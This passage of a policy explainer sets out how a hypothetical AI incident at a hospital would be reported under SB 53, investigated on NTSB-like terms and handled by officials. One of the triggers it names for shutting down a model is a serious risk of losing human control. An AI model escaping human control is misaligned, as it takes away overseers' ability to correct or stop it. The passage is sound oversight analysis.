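The emergency office would send the report to the Attorney General and CAISSI on the day it arrived. SB 53's list of permitted recipients doesn't include foreign governments, so if the hospital were in London, the British authorities would probably have to learn of the case from the US federal government.

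The technical inquiry should be separate from the legal one. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't fine anyone, and courts can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Engineers therefore have less to fear from telling it what went wrong. The verifier in the hospital case could work on the same terms, funded by a pool that all large developers pay into. The Attorney General would gather his own evidence by subpoena.

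While the investigators worked, officials might have to stop the model. According to UA.News, the November proposals would let them do so immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Here that might mean shutting down the developer's test servers but leaving its other models available to customers. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The emergency office would have to review what happened and update its safety guidance.

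The emergency office would then publish a short account that named the developer, described the failure and left out any weakness that attackers could still exploit. Under current law, the first detailed public account might come from a lawsuit or from the developer. If neither provided one, other hospitals could wait up to a year for an anonymised summary, which might not contain enough detail for them to check their own systems.
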